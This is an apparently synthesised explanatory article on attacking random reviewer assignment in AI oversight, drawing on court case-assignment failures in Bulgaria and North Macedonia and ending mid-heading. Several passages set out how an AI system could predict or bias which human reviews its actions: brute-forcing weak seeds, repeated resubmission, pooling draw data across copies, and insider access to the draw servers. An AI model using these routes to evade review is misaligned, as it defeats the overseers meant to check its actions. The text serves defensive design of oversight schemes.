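# Predicting or tampering with the random assignment of reviewers in AI oversight

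## How a random assignment works and where it can be attacked

Random reviewer assignment is a safeguard that lets chance decide who checks a piece of work. AI oversight schemes use it when they hold back certain actions of an AI system, such as a payment or a change to live software, until a human reviewer approves them. A draw uses a random number to pick one reviewer from a pool of people eligible for the case.

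Courts have long assigned judges at random, and some regulators and scientific conferences have tried versions of this for auditors and referees. There are few documented attacks on the random assignment of reviewers in AI oversight, so most claims about them have to be inferred from these older institutions, where the judge, auditor or referee plays the reviewer's role.

### Why assign reviewers at random

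Someone who knows the reviewer in advance can pick a lenient one, offer a bribe, apply pressure, or tailor the submission to the reviewer's habits and blind spots. Drawing the reviewer after submission prevents this, as long as nobody can predict the result. Once the name is known, bribery and pressure are possible again until the decision, so a scheme also has to limit who learns the name.

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the US federal courts, gives similar reasons. According to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), random assignment deters "judge-shopping" (manoeuvring for a preferred judge), promotes impartiality and supports public confidence. Macfarlane (2024) quotes a ruling from 2000 that adds a fair division of the workload. Macfarlane also reports that a few researchers have questioned how random the assignment of judges is in practice.

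Conference refereeing shows how an assignment made without chance can be manipulated. Many conferences score how well each referee fits each paper, then choose the assignment with the highest total score. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, point out that a malicious referee who knows this fixed rule can manipulate its inputs, for example by bidding for a friend's paper. They propose keeping the scores but capping the probability of any single pairing. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a 50% cap preserved 90.8% of the best attainable fit. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) puts the loss of assignment quality from such caps at 5–15%. A scheme that needs expert reviewers can therefore still use chance, although a colluder facing a 50% cap may succeed half the time.

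*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. Half of the 473 plants in the experiment had to accept an auditor picked at random. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee, a technical agency rechecked a random sample of their readings without warning, and in the second year their pay depended on accuracy. Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to do so. The experiment did not test the four changes separately, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

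### From registration to the pool

The Northern District of Illinois, a federal trial court, has used random assignment for more than 50 years and explains the procedure in its local rules. To register a case, a clerk enters its category, and the software issues the next case number. Each category has its own "deck" of judges' names, a term from when the court used physical cards.

For an AI action, registration would fix what the reviewer will judge, its category, and when the request arrived. Whoever controls the category can influence which reviewers are eligible, and whoever can register the same action twice gets two draws. The order of events also matters, and *Local Rule 40.1* of another court forbids anyone from disclosing the judge's identity until after filing.

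Next, the software forms the pool by removing people who have a conflict of interest, are away or lack the right expertise. If only one name remains, the random number has no effect. Some divisions of US courts have a single judge, and litigants could choose that judge by filing there. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference adopted a policy of district-wide random selection for civil suits that seek to block or compel government action. Under the older text of the Northern District of Illinois' *LR40.1. Assignment of Cases*, cases filed in Rockford generally went to the division's only district judge.

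An attacker without access to the draw can also change the pool by getting reviewers disqualified. The Michigan Attorney Discipline Board (1996) considered a charge that lawyers had conspired to make two judges step aside, partly by bringing in co-counsel whose presence would disqualify them. One of the accused lawyers was allegedly a judge's first cousin. The board upheld the dismissal of the charges. An AI system might do something similar by asking a strict reviewer for advice on a task, if the scheme then excluded that reviewer as an interested party.

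Where software matches reviewers to cases by expertise, submitters can influence the assignment by how they word the submission. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* reports earlier work in which background sentences tailored to a target reviewer's publications raised the matching score enough to make that reviewer's assignment likely.

### Workload weights

Reviewers rarely carry equal loads. In the Illinois decks, the chief judge's name appears half as often as a regular active judge's. A reviewer's chance of being selected equals their weight divided by the sum of all weights, so three reviewers with weights 2, 2 and 1 have chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. An insider who edits the weights, or a reviewer who reports a false workload, shifts these odds without changing the random number.

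Decks keep workloads even, but they can make later assignments easier to predict. The Illinois software picks from the unused names that remain, so in principle an observer could track which names have been drawn and narrow down the next one. In a deck of 20 names, each appearing once, the last name is certain after 19 draws. The court's decks are harder to track because names appear more than once and later adjustments change the decks' make-up.

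### Where the random number comes from

Special Publication 800-90A from NIST, the US standards agency, describes two ways to obtain random bits. A hardware generator takes them from an unpredictable physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit. A pseudorandom generator computes them from a starting value called the seed.

A toy generator might start with the seed 7, then repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. This gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, and anyone who knows the rule and the seed gets the same list. Cryptographic generators use much stronger rules, but the seed still determines their output. McKay (2026), presenting the NIST standards to a reading group, lists the seed and the generator's internal state among the values that must stay secret. In many systems, hardware supplies the seed and an algorithm expands it. NIST's *Recommendation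 for RBG Constructions* (2025) completes a series of standards for such systems, which also covers non-cryptographic uses.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about a value. With 20 equally likely reviewers it is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. NIST uses a cautious version called min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest outcome:

H = −log₂(p_max)

If one reviewer receives half of all cases and 19 others share the rest, the min-entropy is just 1 bit, because an attacker who always guesses that reviewer is right half the time.

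The entropy of the seed matters more than its length. If an operator seeds a generator with a four-digit PIN, the seed has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of entropy, whereas the lowest security strength in the NIST standard is 112 bits. An outsider who knows the algorithm and the reviewer pool can try every PIN and compare the output with past assignments. With 20 reviewers, a wrong PIN has only a 1 in 160,000 chance of matching four past assignments, so four are usually enough to identify the right PIN. The outsider can then compute every future draw.

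A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. By NIST's definition, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "reviewer 12" and "reviewer 13" into 256-bit values with no visible relation.

A hash lets an operator commit to a secret, which means publishing a value that fixes the secret in advance without revealing it. An operator might choose a seed and publish its hash on Monday, make the draw on Friday, and then reveal the seed. Anyone can hash the revealed seed and compare the result with Monday's value to check that the operator didn't substitute a different seed. The seed still needs enough entropy to prevent guessing. If it is a four-digit PIN, an observer can find it on Monday evening by hashing all 10,000 candidates. A commitment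 also doesn't stop an operator who already knows Friday's case and pool from testing many seeds on Monday and committing to a convenient one.

### From number to name

The software still has to turn the number into a name, and careless arithmetic can favour some reviewers. Five random bits give a number from 0 to 31. If the software divides by 20 and uses the remainder to pick among 20 reviewers, the first 12 reviewers correspond to two numbers each and the other eight to one, so each of the first 12 is twice as likely to be picked. To fix this, the software can discard any number from 20 to 31 and generate another, or it can start from a far larger number, which makes the imbalance negligible. The NIST standard includes methods of both kinds.

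The order of the list is another weak point. An insider who sees the random number first can rearrange the names so that the number selects a friend. Fixing the numbered list before generating the random number prevents this.

Then someone has to record the result, ideally with the pool, the weights and the random number that produced it. If an insider can run the draw in private, a record of the last run proves little, since the insider may have repeated the draw until a suitable name appeared. The Illinois court has different staff set up the decks and assign the cases, and the deputies who assign cases have no access to the software that sets up the decks. This protects against one dishonest employee acting alone, but two working together might still be able to rig an assignment.

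### Recusals and redraws

A reviewer may have a conflict of interest, fall ill or miss a deadline, so a workable scheme needs redraws. Each one is also another chance at a preferred name. Suppose that k of the n reviewers in the pool are lenient. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/n. If the draws are independent, t draws all miss with probability (1 − k/n)^t. The chance of getting a lenient reviewer at least once is therefore:

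P = 1 − (1 − k/n)^t

With one lenient reviewer in 20, a single draw succeeds 5% of the time. Twenty draws succeed about 64% of the time.

| Draws | 1 lenient reviewer in 20 | 2 in 20 | 5 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% |

The formula assumes that reviewers have equal weights, that the pool stays the same, and that the attacker can recognise a lenient reviewer and stop redrawing. The attacker's chances improve if every redraw excludes the people already drawn, as a redraw after a recusal would. With one lenient reviewer in a pool of 20, ten draws then give a 50% chance of drawing that reviewer instead of 40%, and twenty draws make it certain.

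Some plaintiffs in American intellectual-property suits have used redraws. In a "Schedule A" case, the plaintiff sues a long list of online sellers, sometimes hundreds, and judges disagree about whether the sellers belong in one case. The law professor Sarah Fackrell, in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes plaintiffs who draw a judge they don't want, drop all but one defendant, and refile against the others to get a new draw. Some repeat this until they get a judge they prefer. Marshall Amplification had named the same defendants in three earlier cases before other judges, according to the law firm Leydig (2026). In January 2026 Judge John Robert Blakey dismissed its latest case with prejudice, so the company can't bring the same claims again. Goldman (2026), in *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme Judge-Shopping*, doubts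 that the penalty will change lawyers' behaviour.

That happened in the Northern District of Illinois, where the rules already require a refiled case to go back to its first judge. The rule covers a second case between the same parties on the same subject, and it depends on the filer to identify the earlier case on a form. A plaintiff who changes the list of defendants or leaves the form incomplete may avoid the rule.

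Fines add a cost to each redraw. *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Florida case in which a plaintiff drew a different judge by refiling an identical complaint two days after the court closed the first case. The court fined the lawyer $1,000 and let the new case proceed. If one reviewer in 20 were lenient, reaching that reviewer would take an average of 19 redraws and $19,000 in fines at that rate. Some litigants file again without waiting for the first result. Judge James Lawrence King's *Opinion and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* dealt with plaintiffs who had put two nearly identical complaints before separate judges at the same time.

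An AI system that can withdraw and resubmit an action would probably need almost no time or money for each new draw, so it could make far more attempts than a litigant. The natural defence is to return the same action to the same reviewer, but the scheme then needs a way to recognise an action that has been reworded or split in two. Judging by intent would be harder. Some Schedule A plaintiffs say that they refile to comply with different judges' requirements. ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers* reports that lawyers sanctioned for judge-shopping in a separate case dispute the findings. An AI system that resubmits after correcting a real mistake looks much like one that resubmits to get a different reviewer.

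### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to predict the draw, bias it or bypass it. An attacker who predicts the draw doesn't change the result, but learns the reviewer's name early enough to tailor the submission or wait for a better moment. One who biases it makes some reviewers more likely to be chosen by redrawing, altering the weights or manipulating the pool. One who bypasses it gets the action approved without a genuine draw, for example by labelling the action as a type that needs no review or by assigning the reviewer by hand, as court staff in North Macedonia did when assigning cases.

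Prediction and tampering require different defences and leave different evidence. A secret, high-entropy seed prevents prediction but doesn't stop someone from typing in a reviewer's name. Statistical tests on past assignments can expose a bias, but a draw that an attacker predicted can still look random. If prediction leaves a trace, it is in the attacker's own cases, which may cluster on certain reviewers because the attacker timed them.

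How much an attacker can do depends on their access. An outsider can see past results and submit cases, and may know the algorithm. That is enough to exploit a weak seed or a rule that allows redraws too easily. An insider who runs the software may also be able to read the seed, edit the pool or discard an unwanted result. This was a danger in Bulgaria, where the case-assignment software ran on court computers.

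Much like a litigant, an AI system that submits actions for approval controls the wording, timing and number of its requests. Many copies of it could also pool what they learn about past draws. If the same system maintains the servers that run the draw, or can obtain an administrator's password, it also gains the insider's options. Running the draw on machines that the AI system cannot reach would remove those options, but the system would still control its own submissions.

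## Bulgaria: case-assignment software on court computers

For years, many Bulgarian courts assigned cases at random using a program called LawChoice on their own computers, so whoever controlled the computer had an insider's access. Outside inspectors concluded in 2013 that people could manipulate such software without leaving a trace. Bulgaria moved the assignment to a central server in 2015, and auditors later found serious weaknesses in that system too. The evidence that these systems were insecure is much stronger than the evidence that anyone rigged a particular case.

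Article 9 of the *Judiciary System Act* requires courts to distribute cases at random, electronically and in order of receipt. The Supreme Judicial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges and manages the courts' budget, developed the LawChoice software to do this. Under the council's early *Instruction on the Organisation and Procedure for Using the Software Products*, a court installed its assignment program on a server or on the computer of the person who assigned cases. That person printed and signed a record of each draw, showing the time, the method of selection and the reason for any replacement.

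### How a draw worked

Version 4 of LawChoice dates from late 2013, and the council explained it screen by screen in its *Technical Rules for the Use of Random Case Assignment Software*. A court could install it on one computer, on several computers that shared a sequence of case numbers, or on a server.

After a new installation, the first person to select the court and enter a name and password became the administrator, the only user who could add or delete other users. The rules didn't require the council to confirm who this person was. A court that upgraded from an earlier version kept its existing users and passwords.

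To assign a case, the user entered its year, its type, the registration number of the documents and the case number, in that order. The program then picked a judge at random, in a way meant to keep workloads even. If the case number already had a judge, the program prompted the user to say whether they had made a mistake and, if not, why the court needed another draw. The program saved the answer in its archive and printed it on the record.

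The rules don't describe the random number generator or its seed, so a reader can't tell from them whether an outsider could have predicted a draw. They contain much more information about how an insider could have tampered with one.

### Editable workload figures

For each type of case, users listed the judges, along with each judge's workload percentage and number of cases already received. The program adjusted the counts for part-time workloads, so one case for a judge on a 25% workload counted as much as four cases for a judge on 100%.

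The council included a test example with eight judges on 100%, one on 50% and one on 25%. An exactly proportional distribution of 35 cases would give four to each of the eight, two to the judge on 50% and one to the judge on 25%. The test ran 420 draws, which is 12 times 35.

Users could overwrite the case counts, but the council told them to do so only when a judge joined later than the others. The new judge's count started at zero by default, and the council warned that this judge would then receive many of the new cases until the count caught up with everyone else's. To avoid this, the user had to enter a number close to the other judges' average.

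Suppose nine judges have 40 cases each and the court adds a tenth judge with none. The new judge is 40 cases behind, and so is the likely choice for the next case. A litigant who learns this can file then and have a good chance of getting the new judge.

An insider could create the same situation on purpose by lowering a preferred judge's count before an important case arrives and restoring it afterwards. The program archived changes to these settings, so an inspector with an intact archive could look for a count that fell and then rose.

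The built-in test showed whether workloads evened out over many draws, so it wouldn't reveal an insider steering one valuable case to a chosen judge while keeping the totals even. By inference, an AI oversight scheme that balances its reviewers' workloads has the same weakness.

LawChoice had a separate setting for judges on duty. The user selected their names, and the program started them all with equal workloads. Adding or removing a name made the workloads equal again, so a user could erase the effect of recent assignments by changing the list.

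### Naming, excluding and redrawing

Users could also restrict the draw openly by assigning the case to a named judge, limiting the draw to a few judges, or excluding named judges. The program prompted them for the legal reason and archived it. The rules don't describe any step in which a second person approves the reason.

A user who thought the result unsuitable and believed there was a legal ground for rejecting it could draw again, but had to write down why. The rules set no limit on rejections, so a dishonest user could have kept drawing until a preferred judge came up. Each rejection would leave a written reason in the archive, but this protects the draw only if someone reads the archive and nobody can alter it.

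### What version 4 added and what it left open

Version 4 mainly added a connection to a server at the council. The program sent a record of each assignment to it, and a user couldn't move on to the next case without sending the record. Staff could then compare the paper record in a case file with the copy on the server. The council also encrypted the settings files that directly affected the choice of judge and had the program document those files on the server. Users could no longer print the assignment record through Word.

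These changes made it harder to forge a record afterwards or edit a workload file outside the program, but an authorised user could still change a workload figure on the normal screen, exclude a judge or reject a result.

The program also still ran on a computer the court controlled. It had to decrypt its own settings to use them, so a skilled person with full access to the computer might have been able to extract the key or modify the program. A modified program could have sent the server a false record. These are inferences from the design, not documented attacks.

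Older versions of the program were another problem. After an update, the previous program file stayed in the folder under a name that included the date. The rules explained how to restore it by deleting or renaming the current file and giving its name to the old one. Version 4 changed some settings files so that earlier versions couldn't read them, but the council had told courts to copy the whole folder before upgrading. Someone could probably have used that copy to run the old program, which had no link to the server, and the main clue would have been a missing record.

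### Warnings in 2013

The Bulgarian Institute for Legal Initiatives (BILI), a non-governmental organisation, inspected case assignment at the Supreme Administrative Court, the Supreme Court of Cassation and Sofia City Court in 2013. In *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*, it reported that people could manipulate the programs at the Supreme Administrative Court and Sofia City Court without leaving traces. It considered the Supreme Court of Cassation's software adequately secure. BILI did not identify any rigged cases, but it had made only a limited number of visits and lacked some relevant information, so it recommended more thorough inspections to look for actual abuses.

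On 31 October 2013 the council decided to keep LawChoice and improve it. Courts that used a different program, ASUD, could keep using it. The council also agreed to commission an independent expert review of both programs.

The Bulgarian Judges Association, BILI and four other organisations objected in letters that the association printed in its journal *Judges' Herald* (2013). They asked why the council was keeping a compromised program in most courts when ASUD had proved reliable. They wanted independent experts to examine both programs' source code and check the improved LawChoice, and refused to discuss new assignment rules until the experts had finished.

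The letters also argued that secure software wouldn't be enough. Court presidents decided how the system worked in their own courts, and the IT staff depended on the presidents' goodwill. The organisations wanted to move those decisions to the judges' general assemblies, make the IT staff less dependent on the presidents, and publish all presidents' orders that affected random assignment. These proposals addressed the authorised options in LawChoice, which a source code review might have found to be working as intended.

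### Two insolvency cases

A year later, two insolvency cases at Sofia City Court brought the problem to national attention. The first concerned Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth-largest bank. The council checked how the court had picked the judge and found no record of the initial selection on the court's server. BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, reported in *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* that the court blamed problems with its internet connection. The check found no evidence of this. Council member Kalin Kalpakchiev said that the real reason was still unclear and that there were serious suspicions of manipulation.

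Version 4 couldn't run without an internet connection, but the connection might have failed after the draw and before the record was sent, so the court's explanation could still be true. Without a record of the first selection, an inspector can't rule out that someone rejected its result and drew again. The missing record is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't show who did what.

The second case was the bankruptcy of the Domaine Menada winery and Belvedere Distribution, both subsidiaries of a French group. In a television interview, the French ambassador accused the judge, Roumyana Chenalova, of malpractice and questioned how the court had assigned the case. According to BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*, the judges' association then demanded on 12 December 2014 that the council replace LawChoice at once and use a temporary solution until independent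 specialists had designed a new program. Justice Minister Hristo Ivanov said the government might commission reliable software itself and donate it to the courts.

The council suspended Chenalova in January 2015 over the alleged mishandling of the bankruptcy, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in February, as BTA reported in *Court Releases Judge Roumyana Chenalova on Lv 8,000 Bail*. Neither step established that anyone had rigged the draw.

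### The 2015 inspection and the sanctions

In January 2015 the council set up a commission of its own members to inspect Sofia City Court. The European Commission, which had monitored Bulgaria's judicial reforms since the country joined the EU, summarised the findings in *Bulgaria: Technical Report* (2016). The inspectors found serious mismanagement, including uneven workloads and irregularities in case assignment, and confirmed that people could bypass the random assignment system. Critics had raised problems at the court after an audit in spring 2013, but nobody had acted on them.

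Later checks found that an outside contractor had maintained the system without proper supervision by the court's IT staff. In a letter to the council, Sofia City Court (2016) admitted that its system administrators had previously had no access to the system and hadn't known how it worked. Judicial assistants had been involved in assigning cases until March 2015. The new managers had to correct unexplained differences in the number of cases judges had received. They ended the practice of redistributing existing cases whenever the court created a new panel or gave a vacant one to a new judge.

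The judges' association complained in an open letter of April 2015 that the council's inspection report reached no clear conclusions about who was responsible (BTA, *Union of Judges Demands More Detailed Check of Sofia City Court Performance*). The inspectors hadn't gone through the disputed assignments case by case or considered complaints against individual judges. A general check can show that a court broke its assignment rules, but to prove that someone chose the judge in a particular case, inspectors would have to reconstruct that draw from its records. The investigative website Bivol said the report also confirmed Bivol's own findings that lay judges were not allocated randomly.

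Accounts of the disciplinary cases differ. BTA's April article reported proceedings against the court's president, Vladimira Yaneva, and two deputies. According to the European Commission's technical report, the council was at first unwilling to discipline those responsible. The justice minister asked it several times to do so and challenged its refusals in court. It opened cases against the president and one other judge only at the end of 2015. The Commission criticised this reluctance in *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification mechanism* (2016).

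The council eventually demoted Yaneva for three years, which lowered her salary. BNT's *Former Sofia City Court chief demoted for three years* links the disciplinary case to a check that found poor organisation and a failure to follow random assignment while she ran the court. This is the clearest sanction in the scandal, but the council imposed it for management failures and didn't identify a rigged draw. BTA's *Former Sofia City Court President Yaneva Gets Conditional Sentence* reports that she also received a suspended prison sentence in a separate criminal case about unlawful permission for surveillance.

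### The central system

The council had started an EU-funded project for a central system in 2013, but delays built up and the project ended in December 2014. The council then began work on another system, which went live on 1 October 2015. According to the European Commission's technical report, authorised staff in each court connected to a server at the council over a secure link, using a personal electronic ID. The server made the draw, and the result immediately appeared on a public website. The system logged every action under the account of the person who took it.

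The draw therefore no longer depended on a program and settings files that a court kept on its own computer. But court staff still entered the cases and could use exceptions. The European Commission warned that courts might develop their own rules for "exceptional" cases. Some courts also reported uneven workloads at first, which the authorities expected to be temporary.

The central system could pick only the judge in charge of a case, known as the reporting judge. Some divisions of Sofia City Court still used LawChoice to choose a substitute when another member of a panel was absent, according to the court's letter of January 2016. In some other situations, the court's managers chose substitutes from duty rosters or by fixed rotation. A secure draw for the reporting judge doesn't protect the rest of the panel if the court chooses them by a less secure method.

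### The 2020 security audit

Members of the council later received an information security audit of the central system and sent it to the prosecutor general. On 3 April 2020 prosecutors opened an investigation and described the audit's findings in *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding* (2020). The auditors had found multiple high-risk vulnerabilities, some of which could allow unauthorised changes to assignment data. They believed the developers had built the system without focusing on security.

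One flaw in the central system allowed a user with access to one court to assign cases in another, apparently because the server didn't check which court the user belonged to before carrying out a command. A dishonest user of LawChoice on a local computer could generally affect only the cases assigned there, but the same person might have been able to use the central system to interfere with courts across the country.

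The auditors also found suspicious activity from several IP addresses in the system's logs, which they interpreted as attempts to manipulate the system. This is stronger evidence than the vulnerabilities alone, because it suggests that someone tried to exploit them. It doesn't show that any attempt succeeded or changed which judge was assigned to a case.

The auditors couldn't establish whether anyone had broken in because they lacked full access to the server and its firewall. On the day of the announcement, a prosecutor and an expert went to the council to secure access to the firewall. The outcome of the investigation is unclear.

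Auditors of an AI oversight scheme therefore need access to the server and network logs as well as the list of assignments. If an AI system helps maintain the server, those logs should be stored where it can't alter them.

### The system now in use

Bulgarian courts now assign cases through a module of their unified case management system. The system began issuing electronic court documents in June 2020, according to BTA's *500,000-Plus Cases Instituted in Single Court Information System in 18 Months*. The changeover was gradual, and Sofia District Court, the country's largest, still assigned cases through the older central system in 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. More than 130 of its judges refused to work with the new software until their problems with it were fixed, BNR's *Bulgarian judges protest against new single information system* (2020) reports.

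The developer, Information Services, reported more than 12,300 active users as of November 2025 in *Over 2.4 million cases and 8.7 million court documents have been generated*. Judges log in through a secure channel with a qualified electronic signature. The company says new functions in the assignment module make the choice of reporting judges and other panel members more transparent and fair. The company's own assessment doesn't resolve the questions the 2020 audit raised about the earlier system.

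New software also didn't make courts follow the same rules. In December 2021 the justice ministry found that judicial authorities applied random assignment inconsistently and sometimes went beyond what the regulations allowed, as BTA reported in *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation*.

Workload figures remain a possible target for tampering. Payment-order cases, which use a simplified procedure for claims such as debts, make up about 40% of all incoming court cases. Since July 2025, a central algorithm has distributed them among the country's district courts. It calculates each court's workload from the number and difficulty of its other cases and the number of judges in post, then sends each court enough payment-order cases to bring it up to the average. A court that appeared busier than it was would therefore receive fewer payment-order cases.

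The council's workload committee describes the first months in its *Report on the Activity of the Judicial Map, Workload and Judicial Statistics Committee* (2026). In November 2025 the committee sent court presidents a draft rule change, partly intended to limit opportunities to influence the workload calculations. The report doesn't allege that any court manipulated the calculations. In December the committee asked its legal experts to prepare two versions of the change.

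## North Macedonia: court staff assigning cases by hand

Court staff in North Macedonia could skip the random draw and enter a judge's name themselves, whereas staff in Bulgaria could change the odds of a draw through the software's settings. A government inspection in 2017 found that the main criminal court in Skopje, the capital, was assigning cases by hand. Prosecutors charged the court's former president, Vladimir Panchevski, with choosing the judges in at least 40 cases. A court convicted him in 2020, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2022 and ordered a retrial.

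### How ACCMIS worked and how people got round it

The country's courts manage their files with the Automated Court Case Management Information System, or ACCMIS. When a case arrives, the system should pick a judge at random. The pool of judges depends on who is available and on the court president's annual work schedule, which places each judge in a section, such as criminal cases or misdemeanours.

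In July 2017 a group of independent legal experts visited Skopje at the request of the European Commission. A new government had recently taken office after a scandal over mass illegal wiretapping. The experts found credible signs that people had often interfered with ACCMIS to send sensitive cases to particular judges. Their report, the European Commission's *The former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2017), describes four ways to do this:

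- Court presidents and others with access could override the system. The experts had heard that this had happened.
- A court could transfer a judge it didn't trust to another section, for example from criminal to civil cases.
- The system passed over judges who were on leave. Some judges reportedly arranged to be away when a sensitive case was due, because they wanted to avoid pressure.
- Someone may have exploited differences between cases under the old criminal procedure law and those under its 2013 replacement.

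An override replaces the random draw, whereas a transfer or a well-timed absence only changes which judges are available for it. In that case, the system can still choose at random among the remaining judges, and the record of that choice will look normal.

ACCMIS logged overrides, but nobody had properly audited the log. The Supreme Court and the Judicial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges, could each order an audit but had never done so. Both also had access to the system, as did court presidents and the Ministry of Justice. The experts recommended that only one person be able to change assignments, that the system log the reason for each change, and that the public have a right to see those reasons. Having one authorised person makes it clear who made a change, but it also means that an attacker has to bribe or threaten only that person.

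In September 2016, after a public row over which judges had received two cases, the Judicial Council's president, Zoran Karadjovski, looked the cases up and announced that ACCMIS had assigned them electronically. Truthmeter's *Karadjovski and the Judicial Council remain silent about the ACCMIS* (2018) quotes this assurance and reports that a judge at the criminal court claimed to have warned the council in writing in 2014, though Karadjovski said the council had no such letter. Even if ACCMIS did make both assignments, looking them up wouldn't necessarily show whether someone had removed other judges from the pool beforehand.

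### The 2017 inspection

A justice ministry working group followed up the experts' visit by inspecting how the criminal court, the appeal court in Skopje and the Supreme Court had used ACCMIS in 2016 and 2017. Justice Minister Bilen Saljii presented the results in December 2017.

The criminal court hadn't used the automatic assignment module, according to Nezavisen's *Justice Minister*. Staff had assigned cases by hand, based on the court president's signature and telephone calls with the court's archive. The inspectors also found 860 cases with no judge, which cast doubt on the statistics the court sent to higher courts and the ministry.

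According to a longer list of findings quoted by Truthmeter, the court had excluded judges from automatic assignment without a written decision or a good reason, again using only the president's initials and a phone call. The archivist had also sometimes picked an expert, who then picked the panel of judges. If nobody used the automatic module, it isn't clear why anyone would exclude judges from it. Staff may have used it for some cases, but the minister didn't explain this in the summary, and the ministry classified the full report. Some members of the Judicial Council had to wait for security clearance to read it.

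The criminal court had changed its annual work plans ten times in two years. Each change could alter the pool of eligible judges, so an auditor would need every version, with its dates, to work out who was eligible for a particular case.

The 860 unassigned cases point to another risk. Staff who can hold a case back can wait until certain judges are away before entering it in the draw. An AI oversight scheme could build up a similar backlog of requests without a reviewer. Even if the scheme blocked every action in the backlog, whoever controlled the order in which requests were released would have some influence over who reviewed them.

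Meta.mk also reported that the appeal court did use ACCMIS regularly, except in its administration department. This suggests that the criminal court's problems came more from how people ran it than from a fault in the software. The inspection can't show who was responsible, because it covered a period when the criminal court had more than one president, and most of that period fell after the events in the charge against Panchevski.

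### The case against Vladimir Panchevski

Prosecutors accused Panchevski of choosing judges for certain cases and ordering clerks with access to ACCMIS to assign the cases to them. According to Meta.mk, the president gave some orders orally and others by initialling them, and the clerks made the assignments outside the court's hours for receiving cases. If so, the timestamps in the system's log should help an auditor find these assignments.

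Reports differ on the period. Meta.mk's article on the indictment gives 23 January to 14 September 2016, while MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022) gives 23 January 2013 to 14 September 2016. The earlier start is probably right, since Meta.mk's report on the conviction also describes at least 40 cases between 2013 and 2016. Most of them came from the prosecutors for organised crime and corruption, and two came from the Special Prosecutor's Office, which handled cases arising from the wiretaps.

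Forty cases over that period is about one a month, so an auditor would do better to start with the most sensitive cases than with the judges' overall totals.

The Judicial Council dismissed Panchevski in January 2019 over irregularities in how the court had assigned cases, and an appeal panel upheld the dismissal in June 2020. On 4 August 2020, a court in Veles convicted him of abuse of office and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The appeal court in Skopje reduced the sentence to two and a half years. Panchevski went to prison on 3 February 2022, but within two weeks the Supreme Court overturned both judgments and ordered a retrial. The result of the retrial is unclear, so the overturned conviction doesn't establish whether the charge was true.

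Panchevski told the trial court that the case was a politically motivated show trial, according to Republika, a news site hostile to the government that took office in 2017. In Republika's account, he had refused to admit illegally recorded wiretaps as evidence against officials of VMRO-DPMNE, the party that had lost power, and the new government wanted to remove this obstacle. After the Supreme Court's decision, Republika reported that Panchevski had also complained of discrimination to the Constitutional Court, arguing that other court presidents hadn't been treated this way. Katica Janeva, the Special Prosecutor who had investigated Panchevski, later received a seven-year sentence for abuse of office in a separate case.

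One reason to take this seriously is that the experts who criticised ACCMIS in 2017 had also warned the new government against replacing judges who had misbehaved with others who would do the same for its own side. But Panchevski could have both assigned cases by hand and been a political target. The experts' findings and the inspection support the claim of manual assignment, while Republika's account is mainly about why prosecutors pursued this particular court president.

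*Panchevski v. North Macedonia* (2024) deals with a narrower complaint. The European Court of Human Rights asked the government whether Panchevski's detention before the verdict was lawful, given the claim that judicial immunity still applied, but its questions don't concern the assignment of cases.

### Moving judges out of the pool

Another court president, Supreme Court judge Stojanche Ribarev, lost a judicial post over a method that didn't require assigning cases by hand. He was acting president of the criminal court from March to October 2017. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ribarev v. North Macedonia* (2025) sets out the Judicial Council's findings.

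In the work schedule for 2017, Ribarev moved five judges from criminal cases to the misdemeanour section, although the section's head had said it didn't need them. The five received no new cases of either kind and kept working on their old ones. On 3 July, as soon as the Special Prosecutor's deadline for filing indictments had passed, Ribarev moved them back. The council concluded that the transfer had existed only on paper and was meant to keep the Special Prosecutor's cases away from these judges. It is unclear whether the judges wanted to avoid the cases or someone else wanted to keep the judges off them.

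If an insider removes five judges from a pool of ten equally likely ones, each remaining judge's chance of being assigned rises from 10% to 20%. If the five removed were the only strict judges, the submitter is certain to get a lenient one.

In December 2018 the council's own commission found nothing wrong with the work schedule, but in October 2019 it reported that some assignments had contradicted the schedule. The first formal accusation concerned two judges who had received criminal cases while in the misdemeanour section. The council member behind the accusation later changed it to concern five judges who had received no new cases. An appeal panel quashed Ribarev's dismissal in 2021, partly because Ribarev had had no chance to contest the new accusation. The council dismissed Ribarev again in 2022. In November 2025 the Strasbourg court held that the lack of any appeal against the second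 dismissal had violated Ribarev's right of access to a court. It did not decide whether the transfers were improper.

The case suggests that an AI oversight scheme should record every change to the reviewer pool as carefully as it records the draws. An auditor could then look for reviewers who left shortly before a sensitive request and came back soon after.

### Waiting for the right turn

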